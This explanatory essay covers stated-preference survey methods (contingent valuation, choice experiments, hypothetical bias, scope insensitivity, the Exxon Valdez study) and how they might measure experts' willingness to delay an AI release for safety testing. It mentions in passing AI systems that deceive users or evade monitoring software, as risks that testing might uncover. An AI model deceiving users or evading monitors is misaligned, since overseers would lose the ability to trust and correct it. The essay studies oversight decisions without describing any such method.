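# Stated-preference surveys for measuring how experts trade AI delay against safety knowledge

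## What would be measured, and how stated-preference surveys work

Researchers use stated-preference surveys to infer what people value from what they say they would choose. Economists use them for things that have no market price, such as clean water in a river or the survival of a species that most people will never see. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1947, and Robert Davis first put it into practice in 1963. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016), a set of best-practice recommendations by twelve researchers, reports that there were at least 7,500 such studies by 2011.

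The decision is whether to release an AI system now or to wait and test it. Waiting postpones any good the system would do, but it may reveal more about its dangers, such as whether it deceives its users or can evade the software that monitors it. A survey could try to measure a well-informed person's willingness to wait, which is the longest delay, in months, that they would accept for a given gain in this knowledge. No published survey appears to have asked AI experts about this trade-off in the form that economists use, so evidence on whether such a survey would work has to come from related subjects.

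A regulator could use the number. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Officials with these powers would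 have to decide how long the safety work may take and which answers justify holding a model back. A company setting its own release date has to make the same decisions, even without a law.

Knowledge is worth a delay only if it could change what somebody does, which is the idea behind the value of information. An expert may accept a long delay because they believe the danger is likely or because they are strongly averse to it, so the length of the delay alone does not separate their beliefs from their values.

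### Contingent valuation

In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say whether they would pay a given price for one described change. The questionnaire begins with a scenario that describes the current situation, what would change, and what would bring the change about. It then describes the payment vehicle, which is the means by which respondents would pay, such as a tax or a higher utility bill, and specifies who would pay, how often and for how long. Finally, it states the price, and respondents answer yes or no.

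Johnston and colleagues prefer a single yes/no question per respondent when the good is a public one, because it gives people an incentive to answer truthfully. Someone who would rather have the programme at the stated price gains nothing by voting against it. This holds only if the payment binds everyone when the programme goes ahead, and if respondents believe that their answers may affect what happens and what they will have to pay (economists call this consequentiality). Open questions such as "how much would you pay?" do worse, drawing many zeros and many implausibly large sums.

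A single yes or no reveals only whether one person's limit lies above or below one price. Researchers therefore assign different prices to different respondents at random and trace how the share of yeses falls as the price rises. With months in place of dollars, some experts would see a delay of three months and others six, twelve or twenty-four. If 80, 65, 45 and 20 percent of them said yes, the median willingness to wait would lie a little short of a year. (These figures are invented, like all the AI examples below.)

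Experts bear very little of the cost of an AI delay, which falls on everyone who would have used the system. Unlike their willingness to pay a tax from their own income, the delay they would accept is therefore closer to a judgement on society's behalf than to a personal price. They may also doubt that the delay would stay fixed, since a regulator could extend it, or that it would achieve anything if a rival released a similar system in the meantime. Johnston and colleagues recommend a payment vehicle that is realistic, familiar and binding, and that respondents regard as fixed. For an AI survey, that means stating who imposes the delay and whether competitors must wait too.

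### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, the researcher breaks the change into attributes, gives each attribute several levels, and repeatedly asks the respondent to choose between options that combine these levels. One option might be to release the system today with nothing further known, and another might be to wait six months for tests by an outside laboratory that would settle whether the system evades monitoring. The next question changes the delay, the tester or the finding. The researcher uses many such choices to estimate how much each attribute matters to respondents.

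Four lengths of delay, three possible findings, two kinds of tester and a yes or no on whether rivals also wait make 48 different options, more than anyone will be willing to compare in pairs. Researchers therefore show each respondent a selection, chosen according to an experimental design. The smallest designs assume that the weight of one attribute does not depend on the level of another. If a month of delay seems worse when rivals do not have to wait, which is quite likely, such a design gives biased weights, and researchers cannot detect the bias from the data. For this reason, Johnston and colleagues say that designs should generally allow for interactions between attributes.

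Because researchers write the options in a stated-preference survey, they can vary each attribute independently. In real release decisions, attributes tend to move together. If developers spent longest testing their most capable systems, and customers were also most impatient for those systems, researchers could not tell from past releases how much weight anyone put on delay and how much on danger.

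Asking several questions also yields more data from each respondent, which helps when few qualified experts are available. But respondents then have an incentive to answer truthfully only under stronger assumptions, and tired respondents may resort to a rule of thumb, such as always picking the shortest delay. Johnston and colleagues do not think either method is better in general. They suggest contingent valuation when the decision concerns a fixed package, such as the damage from an oil spill, and a choice experiment when decision-makers need a value for each part. Knowledge about an AI system comes in parts, and a regulator would want to know which parts experts would wait for, so a choice experiment seems the better fit here.

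### From choices to an exchange rate

The usual analysis rests on a random-utility model, an idea that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s and that Daniel McFadden later developed in economics. Each option has a score, its utility, made up of a weighted sum of the option's attributes and an error term. The error stands for everything that affects the choice and that the researcher does not see. With only two attributes the score is

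$$U = \beta_K K + \beta_D D + \varepsilon$$

where *K* is 1 if the tests settle the question and 0 if they do not, *D* is the delay in months, the two *β*s are the weights, and *ε* is the error. The respondent chooses the option with the higher score. Because the errors are random, the model yields only probabilities, and if the errors follow a particular, slightly lopsided bell curve, those probabilities take the logit form:

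$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{e^{V_{\text{wait}}}}{e^{V_{\text{wait}}} + e^{V_{\text{now}}}}$$

Here *V* is the score without its error.

Suppose one expert's weights are 1.2 for certainty and −0.1 for each month of delay. Releasing now, with nothing learned, scores 0. Waiting six months for the answer scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the formula gives a 65 percent chance that the expert chooses to wait. At eighteen months the score is −0.6 and the chance falls to 35 percent. At twelve months both options score 0, so the expert's willingness to wait is twelve months. In general, willingness to wait is −*β<sub>K</sub>*/*β<sub>D</sub>*, the negative of the weight on certainty divided by the weight on a month of delay. Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution.

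Researchers infer the weights from the choices. Suppose 65 responses in 100 favour waiting when the delay is six months, and 35 in 100 do when it is eighteen. The natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two options' scores, which is about 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. Twelve extra months lower the score by 1.2, so each month lowers it by 0.1, and an answer that took no time would score 1.2. Real surveys have more attributes and messier data, so software searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

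The weights mean little individually, because a large weight can reflect either a strong preference or consistent choices. An expert who chose more consistently might have weights of 2.4 and −0.2. That expert would also wait twelve months, but would accept the six-month wait 77 percent of the time instead of 65. Taking the ratio removes this ambiguity, provided that the noise affects both attributes alike.

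The ratio is unstable when respondents hardly react to delay, because the divisor is then close to zero. If a month of delay had a weight of −0.01 instead of −0.1, the acceptable wait would rise from twelve months to ten years, even though respondents cared no more about certainty. The rate can also depend on what rivals do. If a month of delay weighs −0.2 when rivals press ahead and −0.1 when they also stop, the same expert would wait six months in the first case and twelve in the second. A survey that didn't mention rivals would produce some blend of the two.

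### Paying for knowledge and being paid to go without it

Willingness to pay is the most a person could give up for a change and be no worse off than before. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define it for an environmental improvement as the sum that satisfies

$$v(P_0, Q_0, y) = v(P_0, Q_1, y - \text{WTP})$$

where *v* is the highest well-being the person can reach, *P*<sub>0</sub> stands for prices, *Q*<sub>0</sub> and *Q*<sub>1</sub> for the environment before and after, and *y* for income. Willingness to wait is the same idea with time in place of income: the person is indifferent between release today in ignorance and release that many months later with the answer in hand.

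Willingness to accept is the least a person would take in return for going without the change. Which of the two measures a survey should use depends on the starting point. If developers may release whenever they like, the survey should ask how long the expert would wait for the knowledge. If the law already requires tests, it should ask how much sooner the system would have to arrive to make up for skipping them. In the simple model above, both questions give the same answer. If the law required an eighteen-month test, the invented expert would give it up for release at month six, which is again a difference of twelve months.

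In practice, willingness to accept can far exceed willingness to pay. Ziv Carmon and Dan Ariely found that people wanted more than ten times as much to part with tickets to a big basketball game as others would pay for them. Johnston and colleagues say the choice of measure should depend on the rights people believe they have and the situation they start from. But they add that respondents reject willingness-to-accept scenarios more often and that it is harder to write questions for these scenarios that elicit truthful answers, so most studies ask about willingness to pay even where it may misstate the value. In an AI survey, the same experts, asked about the same tests, could well favor shorter waits if the baseline were release on demand than if it were mandatory testing.

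### Three tests of validity

Indifference is a state of mind, so no one can look up the true answer. Bishop and Boyle compare the researcher to an archer. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is whether they cluster around the bull's eye. A larger sample tightens the cluster without moving it. Surveying the same people twice is a common check on reliability, but a changed answer isn't always noise. A survey on an oil spill in Spain found a lower value in 2009 than in 2006, which its authors attributed to the recession. AI moves so fast that experts might change their answers within a year for good reasons.

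**Content validity** concerns whether the question, and the rest of the study's design and conduct, suit what the researchers want to measure. An expert who reads that six months of tests will settle whether a system deceives its users may not believe it, and may answer about a weaker, more realistic test without saying so. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more when the good is unfamiliar. They also recommend follow-up questions to find out whether respondents accepted the scenario. These questions can also identify protest answers, which are refusals, zeros or extreme figures from people who reject the terms of the question instead of reporting a value.

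**Construct validity** concerns whether answers change as theory predicts. Fewer experts should agree to a longer delay, and they should wait longer for tests that settle more. Answers fail this check when they show scope insensitivity, in which stated values barely change when the amount of the good changes greatly. Researchers also compare two methods that aim to measure the same value, but Bishop and Boyle point out that both may be wrong in the same direction, so agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

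**Criterion validity** concerns whether answers match a measure that people already trust, usually real choices with real money. The economist Anthony Scott wrote in 1965, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they do when the choice is real. In 1979 Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein measured it by offering goose hunters cash for their permits. Johnston and colleagues report that the hunters' stated selling prices were about 60 percent too high, while the amounts they said they would pay were below the cash prices at which hunters actually sold. There is no comparable real choice against which to check survey answers about AI delay. Companies sometimes hold models back, but a few people make those decisions under commercial pressure, and nobody can rerun them with a longer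 wait or a better test.

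## The Exxon Valdez survey and whether people would really pay

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could prove their losses from catches and market prices. Many people who had never been to the Sound also minded the damage, but nothing they bought or did showed how much. Economists call what these people lost passive-use value. A US appeals court ruled in 1989 that public authorities could claim compensation for it, so Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, needed to estimate the loss.

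Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey. The economists and survey researchers who ran it reported the results to the state's Attorney General in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992). Carson, Mitchell and colleagues later described the work for other economists in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

### A vote on escort ships

The team spent about eighteen months on the questionnaire and tested it in six focus groups and four pilot surveys. They compared two payment vehicles, a tax and higher oil prices, and chose the tax partly because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made gasoline prices unpredictable. They asked for a single payment because people in the focus groups did not feel committed to paying for more than a few years. When they had no good reason to prefer one design over another, they chose the one likely to produce a lower estimate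 of what people would pay. For instance, interviewers showed no photographs of oiled birds, and the analysts counted "not sure" as a no.

Each interview took 40 minutes, and the interviewer spent nearly half of that explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another like it. Respondents learned that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. Under the plan, two large Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound for ten years, until every tanker had a double hull. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax towards the plan. The interviewer gave some good reasons for voting against it, such as having more important things to spend the money on, then asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it cost their household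 a certain sum.

The sample came from about 1,600 homes across the United States. Excluding empty homes and households that did not speak English, 75.2 percent responded, giving 1,043 interviews. The team randomly assigned each home one of four prices.

| One-time tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

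Support fell as the price rose, as it should, though it hardly changed between $30 and $60. Everyone then heard a second price, higher if they had voted for the plan and lower if they had not. Someone who accepts $30 and refuses $60 has a limit between the two, so the second question narrows the range considerably. But it also makes some answers less honest. Carson and colleagues suspected that some people who had accepted the first price refused the higher one because they thought the government would waste the extra money, and that others refused the lower price because they expected a worse plan. Both reactions lower the estimate.

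### From votes to $2.8 billion

A curve fitted to all the answers gave a median of $30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $26 to $35. The team multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they presented as a lower bound.

The mean from the same curve was $97, because a minority of households would have paid far more than $30. Adjusting the curve to allow for people who would pay nothing lowered the mean to $79 and gave a national total of $7.19 billion. Even the most cautious way of calculating a mean gave a total of $4.87 billion. The same votes can therefore produce national totals that differ by a factor of two and a half, depending on which average the analyst reports. The median is the price at which the plan would just win a referendum, while a cost-benefit analysis needs the mean. In an AI survey the gap could easily be wider,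 because a few experts willing to wait decades for an answer would raise the mean by years without changing the median.

Answers also depended on whether respondents believed the plan would work. About a third thought the escort ships would prevent less than a great deal of the damage, and these people would pay much less. The team estimated that the median would have been $42 if everyone had thought the plan completely effective. Correcting for people who had pictured more or less damage than the interviewer described lowered it to $27. With both corrections, and a third for people who objected that Exxon should pay, it came to $48. These corrections assume that a doubter, once persuaded, would value the plan as much as a similar person who had believed in it from the start, and nobody can check that. I expect more than a third of AI experts to doubt that six months of testing would settle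 anything, because they know a lot about how safety tests fail, so the correction would matter more for them.

When another survey organisation gave the final questionnaire to a national sample two years later, the estimates were almost identical. That is good evidence that the survey was reliable, but not that it was valid.

Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon for $1 billion in damages and restitution, and Exxon spent over $2 billion more on responding to the spill and restoring the area. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, adds the two and reports that Exxon had seen the survey results before it settled. The total doesn't validate the survey's estimate of $2.8 billion, although it is close, because two thirds of it was Exxon's own spending and the parties also disagreed about how far maritime law limited the company's liability. The survey mattered because almost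 all of the $2.8 billion was passive-use value, which only a survey could estimate. By comparison, Carson cites an estimate by Jerry Hausman and two other economists that put the value of the lost recreation trips at $4 million.

### Exxon's critics and the NOAA panel

According to the magazine Choices (1993), Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute also commissioned economists at the consulting firm Cambridge Economics to study contingent valuation after the settlement. Exxon sponsored a conference too, and Hausman edited the resulting book, which concluded overall that the method is unreliable. Its authors argued, among other things, that people would pay about the same to save a few birds as to save a great many.

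The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the US rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel to decide whether the critics were right. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired it. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that a court could reasonably start from the results of a well-run survey when assessing damages. The panel expected people to overstate what they would pay, so it wanted researchers to compensate by favoring methods that lowered the estimate at every step.

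Their main rules were these:

- Draw a random sample of the population and interview people in person if possible, because mail surveys reach too few people and those who care most are likeliest to reply.
- Ask for a yes or no vote on a plan at a stated price, and ask what people would pay, not what they would accept.
- Describe the plan accurately, and remind people just before the vote of similar resources that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money.
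- Offer a "no answer" option, and ask everyone why they voted as they did.
- Test whether people understood and believed the scenario, and whether they value a larger good more highly.

The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call the findings unreliable if the refusal rate was high or if respondents did not understand the task. Carson's team had already followed most of these rules in its Exxon Valdez survey. The main addition was a formal test that varied the size of the good.

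Arrow and colleagues point out that officials who decide on public goods without a referendum are assumed to know more than voters, but that this expertise, if it exists, is about means and costs. They suggested comparing some surveys with the judgement of an expert panel to check whether respondents were well informed. In an AI survey, experts would be both the respondents and the source of that informed judgement. Someone who knows how often a test misses deception is qualified to say what six months of testing would reveal, but has no special standing on how much the public should give up to find out.

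### Hausman against Carson

Nearly twenty years later, Hausman and Carson argued the matter again in the same issue of an economics journal. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) named three problems that research had failed to solve: people overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their values hardly respond to how much of the good is on offer. He thought respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", so a survey number was worse than no number and should have "zero weight in public decision-making". He pointed to other ways of deciding, and the OECD observes in a review of the dispute that he was content to let experts set values.

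Carson replied that leaving out passive-use value means counting it as zero, which is "never likely to be the right choice". He also argued that people make mistakes and react to framing in shops and elections too, and economists don't throw away market data for that reason. Carson disclosed that he had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment of the spill, and Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon paid for.

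I think Hausman's best point is that the method's defenders argue in a circle. A study fails some test, they blame poor design, and the next study fails as well. If "well designed" only means "gave a sensible answer", no result could ever count against the method. The defence works only if someone can say beforehand which designs will fail and in which direction. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argued only that dismissing the method was unwarranted. There is now enough evidence about overstatement to go further than that.

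### How much people overstate

In a Montana experiment that the NOAA panel discussed, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawned, and asked another group to give money on the spot. More people in the first group said they would give than gave in the second. But those who said yes promised about as much as the actual donors gave, so the hypothetical question mainly overstated how many people would give.

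Researchers usually express hypothetical bias as a ratio. Someone who says $30 and pays $10 has a ratio of 3. Three reviews have pooled such experiments, and their headline figures look quite different:

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, examined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of only 1.35. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed over 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. A news report on their work, therapytoronto.ca's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering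 surveys*, says stated spending was almost twice real spending overall.

Much of the disagreement is about averages. The mean ratio in Murphy and colleagues' data was 2.60, not far from List and Gallet's figure, but a few very large ratios pulled it up. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and in the typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third.

The reviewers also chose different studies. List and Gallet included experiments on what people would accept as well as on what they would pay. Two of those observations, both from a single study, had ratios at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study used one kind of question for the hypothetical value and another for the real one. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same kind of question for both values. These criteria reduced the 59 studies they had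 found to 28 and excluded 13 yes/no studies that reported only the share of people who said yes, so the question format that the NOAA panel preferred may be underrepresented.

Larger stated values went with larger ratios. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at a stated $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55, though the paper also gives milder figures, with almost no overstatement at $10 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. I would be careful with this pattern, since overstatement itself makes some of the stated values large. Bias was smaller when questions asked people to choose instead of naming a sum. It was larger in student samples, but every student study was also a laboratory experiment, so the setting might have caused the difference.

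The simplest model would cut the Exxon Valdez survey's $30 median to about $11, and the milder figures would cut it to about $16. Carson would reject either correction. He points out that in many of these experiments, researchers told the hypothetical group repeatedly that their answers would affect nothing, whereas a good survey stresses that the answers may influence the government. He prefers to compare surveys with what people spend on things such as travel to a fishing site or a house with cleaner air. In 616 such comparisons from 83 studies, the survey values averaged 0.89 of the values from behaviour. But these comparisons cover goods that people use, and the values from behaviour are also estimates that depend on a statistical model. Carson also found signs that journals favour ratios near one or very large ones, which suggests that economists on both sides publish what they expected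 to find.

Newer evidence on willingness to accept conflicts with List and Gallet's. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, found that most studies showed no hypothetical bias or less than is usual for willingness to pay. In their own field experiment, people's hypothetical and real selling prices for a container of honey did not differ significantly. Overstatement may therefore be a weaker reason to avoid willingness-to-accept questions in an AI survey than economists used to think.

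### Two checks against real decisions

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet listing attributes such as each applicant's age, origin and education, so the votes were very nearly a choice experiment with real consequences. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior*, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) later asked Swiss respondents to judge hypothetical applicants described by the same attributes, and compared each attribute's effect with its effect in the real votes. The best design presented applicants in pairs, and its estimates were on average within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

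This is encouraging for a choice experiment on AI delay, which also depends on the weights of attributes. The Swiss voters were deciding about other people, as AI experts would be, and paid nothing themselves. However, the study only shows that a survey can recover how much one attribute matters compared with another, and leaves open whether a survey can recover how much anyone would give up. The NOAA panel noted a similar pattern in market research, where surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand.

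Willingness to wait lies somewhere between the two. It is a ratio of two weights, but one of them is the weight on delay, which a survey may understate. The expert in the earlier example, with a weight of 1.2 on certainty and −0.1 on each month of delay, would wait twelve months. If the same expert would give each month a weight of −0.2 in a real decision, the true figure is six. A survey could therefore rank five kinds of safety test correctly and still report twice the true wait for each.

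Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) worked out the conditions under which people should answer a series of yes/no choices truthfully, then ran a choice experiment in the field on tree planting in Quebec. Some participants made choices that could oblige them to pay, while others' choices had no direct financial consequences. The results suggested that people can answer truthfully even without a binding payment, provided they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But participants reported that belief themselves, so those who held it may have differed in other ways, such as taking the exercise more seriously.

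### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a short script called cheap talk. Before the valuation question, the researcher explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks respondents to answer as if the payment were real. Results are mixed. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that the script works better for public goods, when paired with a reminder of the respondent's budget, and when combined with other remedies. It also works better where the bias is larger, so some of the studies that found no effect may have had little bias to remove.

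Researchers can also ask everyone who said yes how certain they are, for instance on a scale from one to ten, and count the uncertain ones as noes. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that this can remove the bias completely, or even overcorrect it. But the result depends on the cut-off. Counting only those at eight or above gives a lower value than counting those at seven or above, and without real payments researchers cannot tell which is right. AI experts' scores would also be harder to interpret, because an expert might be sure that society should wait six months for an answer but unsure whether the tests would provide one. A low score could reflect doubt about the trade-off or doubt about the tests, and only the first is a reason to turn a yes into a no.

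Carson and the economist Theodore Groves made a more fundamental proposal in 2007. They wanted to make the question consequential instead of correcting the answers to an idle one. Suppose a plan is worth *v* to a respondent and costs them *c*, and there is a chance *p* that their answer tips the decision. Their expected gain from saying yes instead of no is

$$p\,(v - c)$$

If *p* is zero, all answers are equally good for the respondent, and theory predicts nothing. If *p* is above zero, however small, the respondent gains from saying yes exactly when the plan is worth more to them than it costs. The argument requires that payment be compulsory and that the offer be final, so that the answer cannot affect later offers.

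It also explains why some surveys err in predictable directions, which is needed to answer Hausman's complaint. People who want a charity to mount an appeal have an incentive to promise money and then let others pay. Those who want a new product have reason to say they would buy it, since that makes it more likely to reach the shops. If the product is already on sale, they have reason to sound reluctant, in the hope of a lower price. Carson reports that surveys do err in these directions. The charity case applies fairly directly to AI, because a researcher who wants a voluntary pause has an incentive to say that their own laboratory would join one, whether or not it would.

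In strict theory any positive chance of influence is enough, but Vossler and colleagues found that a weak chance was not. One possible reason is that people also get some satisfaction from giving the approved answer, whatever happens afterwards. If this satisfaction is *w*, the gain from saying yes becomes

$$p\,(v - c) + w$$

Suppose an expert thinks the knowledge is worth a six-month delay, but the survey proposes twelve. Suppose also that they get satisfaction from approving of caution, which they value at a tenth of a month. If their answer has a one in ten chance of tipping the decision, the expected value of saying yes is −0.6 + 0.1 months, so they say no. If the chance is one in a hundred, the value is −0.06 + 0.1 months, so they say yes to twice the delay they think is justified. A researcher therefore has to persuade respondents that the survey matters quite a lot, which is hard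 to do truthfully unless some authority has promised to use it.

Penn and Hu found in their 2018 review that consequentiality, cheap talk, certainty questions and the choice-experiment format were all associated with less bias. A researcher could use all four together, but none was designed for respondents who know their answers count and want to push the result in one direction.

### When respondents have a stake

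Members of the public rarely expect a survey to change the law, but AI experts might well expect it, since governments consult them and journalists report what they say. That belief would prevent most careless answers, but it would also give experts a reason to answer strategically. The strength of that reason depends on what they think will happen to the results.

Suppose a regulator announces that it will set the delay at the average of one hundred experts' answers. Ninety-nine of the answers average four months, and the last expert thinks nine months would be right. Answering nine would raise the average to 4.05 months, while answering sixty would raise it to 4.56, which is closer to what this expert wants. The NOAA panel distrusted open-ended questions partly for this reason, because a large answer is "a costless way to make a point". If the regulator used the median instead, an expert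 who wants more than the middle figure would gain nothing by exaggerating, because nine and sixty would have the same effect on it.

A yes/no question encourages honest answers only if the proposal is final. If the choice is between a twelve-month delay and no delay, an expert who favours nine months has to decide which is better. But if they expect officials to fit a curve to everyone's answers and pick a shorter delay, they have a reason to say yes to twelve months even if they would prefer no delay to one that long. A choice experiment is more vulnerable to such strategic answers, because someone who answers ten questions about delays and tests can see that the researcher is estimating weights and can skew all ten answers to influence them.

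Many experts would also gain or lose personally. An engineer with shares in an AI company may lose money if a release slips. Someone who runs safety tests for a living may find that a mandatory delay brings in work. If *s* is the personal loss from the delay, in the same units as before, the expert's gain from saying yes is

$$p\,(v - c - s) + w$$

Making the survey more consequential raises *p*, which reduces the relative importance of *w* but does not change *s*. Suppose an engineer believes society should wait up to twelve months for the answer, but owns shares that make any delay as unwelcome to them as eight extra months. They would then accept a delay of only four months, so they have a reason to vote against a six-month delay however seriously they take the survey. This is a distortion here because the regulator wants a judgement on society's behalf, though it would not be one in a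 survey of ordinary taxpayers.

Cheap talk and certainty questions don't solve this problem, because the engineer isn't answering carelessly and may be certain. Researchers can ask about shareholdings, employers and sources of funding, and compare the answers of people with and without a stake. A difference would not prove dishonesty, because people who fear AI less are more likely to join a company that builds it. Researchers could also tell a random half of the experts, truthfully, that a regulator will receive the results. If the answers of company employees and safety testers differed more in that half than in the other, strategic answering would be a likely explanation.

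As another safeguard, the NOAA panel wanted both sides in a lawsuit to approve the critical features of a survey before anyone ran it. For an AI survey, developers and their critics would have to agree in advance on the scenario, the delays and the method of analysis. Neither side could then easily blame the questionnaire for the results, though the agreement would not make anyone's answers impartial.

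The number of experts also limits how precise the results can be. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) describe the single yes/no question as the "gold standard" among economists, but show that its data are often poor. Across 120 data sets with an average of 433 respondents, support did not fall as the price rose in 22 percent of the comparisons between prices. The Exxon Valdez team had about 260 people at each price. Dividing 200 AI experts among four lengths of delay would leave 50 for each, and a result of 50 percent in favour would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Asking each expert several questions would give more precise estimates, but it would also give experts who answer strategically more chances to steer the result.

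## Migratory birds in oil ponds and insensitivity to scope

The NOAA panel wanted researchers to check whether people would pay more for a larger good, partly because people in an Exxon-funded study would not. The economists who ran the study, at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, wanted a less emotional subject than the Alaskan spill, and one of them had read a newspaper article about birds that die in ponds of waste oil.

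For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta and gave them a questionnaire about waterfowl that land in open oil ponds in the southwestern United States. A proposed federal rule would require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the netting. Some read that the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The researchers also expressed each number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on their migration route.

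| Birds saved each year | Share of the waterfowl, as worded | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 |

Respondents offered 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds, but less than 0.05 cents per bird to save 200,000. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this simple test of sensitivity to scope. In a companion experiment with 1,607 people, his team found that respondents would pay no more for a plan covering all oil spills than for one covering only small spills. The team concluded that contingent valuation was not accurate enough for deciding what a company should pay for lost passive-use value.

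### Was it just a bad survey?

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames the survey for the insensitivity to scope. Shoppers filling in a form at a mall have little reason to concentrate, and their answers in this study bore little relation to their other characteristics, which suggests that many did not think hard. In the oil-spill experiment, the larger plan also had a lower chance of success, so respondents had a reason not to pay more for it. The percentages in the bird questionnaire may also have hidden the difference in size, because someone who read only the percentage would have seen a small share of the population in every version, about 2 percent at most.

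A few enormous answers also distorted the averages. After trimming the extremes, Carson found that payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved. But his fitted line starts at about $47 and rises by $17 when the netting saves 2 percent of the birds, roughly a third more money for a hundred times as many birds. He concedes that anyone who accepts a quick mall survey as evidence should probably count this one against the method.

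David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The mean payments were $84, $62 and $122. Carson points out that without the two largest answers the means become $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds. Removing answers after seeing the results is risky because an analyst can usually find some cut that produces the expected pattern. Even with this cut, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean payment by less than two thirds.

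### Why the number might not matter

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, think people answer such questions by picturing one typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The picture produces a feeling, and the respondent turns the strength of that feeling into dollars. The picture is the same whether 20,000 birds die or 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues see the same neglect of quantity elsewhere, for example when people look back on a painful medical procedure and pay little attention to how long it lasted.

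Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov had also asked people about 37 public issues, with some respondents saying how much they would pay and others rating importance or political support. The issues ranked in much the same order on every measure. That fits the theory, but it doesn't rule out the economists' view, since people with ordinary economic preferences would also pay most for what they consider most important.

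Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier proposed that respondents are buying moral satisfaction. Giving to a good cause feels good, and saving 2,000 birds may feel as good as saving 200,000. Carson answers that economists needn't care about motives, provided the person would really pay. That is a fair answer if a government only wants to know whether people would pay for a particular programme, but it doesn't help the government choose between a small programme and a large one. In an AI survey, moral satisfaction is the *w* in the earlier formula, and a better test need not increase it. An expert who approves a six-month delay because caution feels responsible might approve it just as readily for a poor test as for a good one.

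Kahneman and Knetsch also described an effect they called embedding, in which the value people place on a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. In a telephone survey, people who were asked only about rescue equipment and personnel offered $123 on average. A second group first valued disaster preparedness, then allocated $75 of that sum to rescue. A third group started with environmental services as a whole and, after narrowing down to rescue, allocated only $14 to it. Carson does not consider this an anomaly, because people who have already paid for many other things have less money left and may feel less need for one more.

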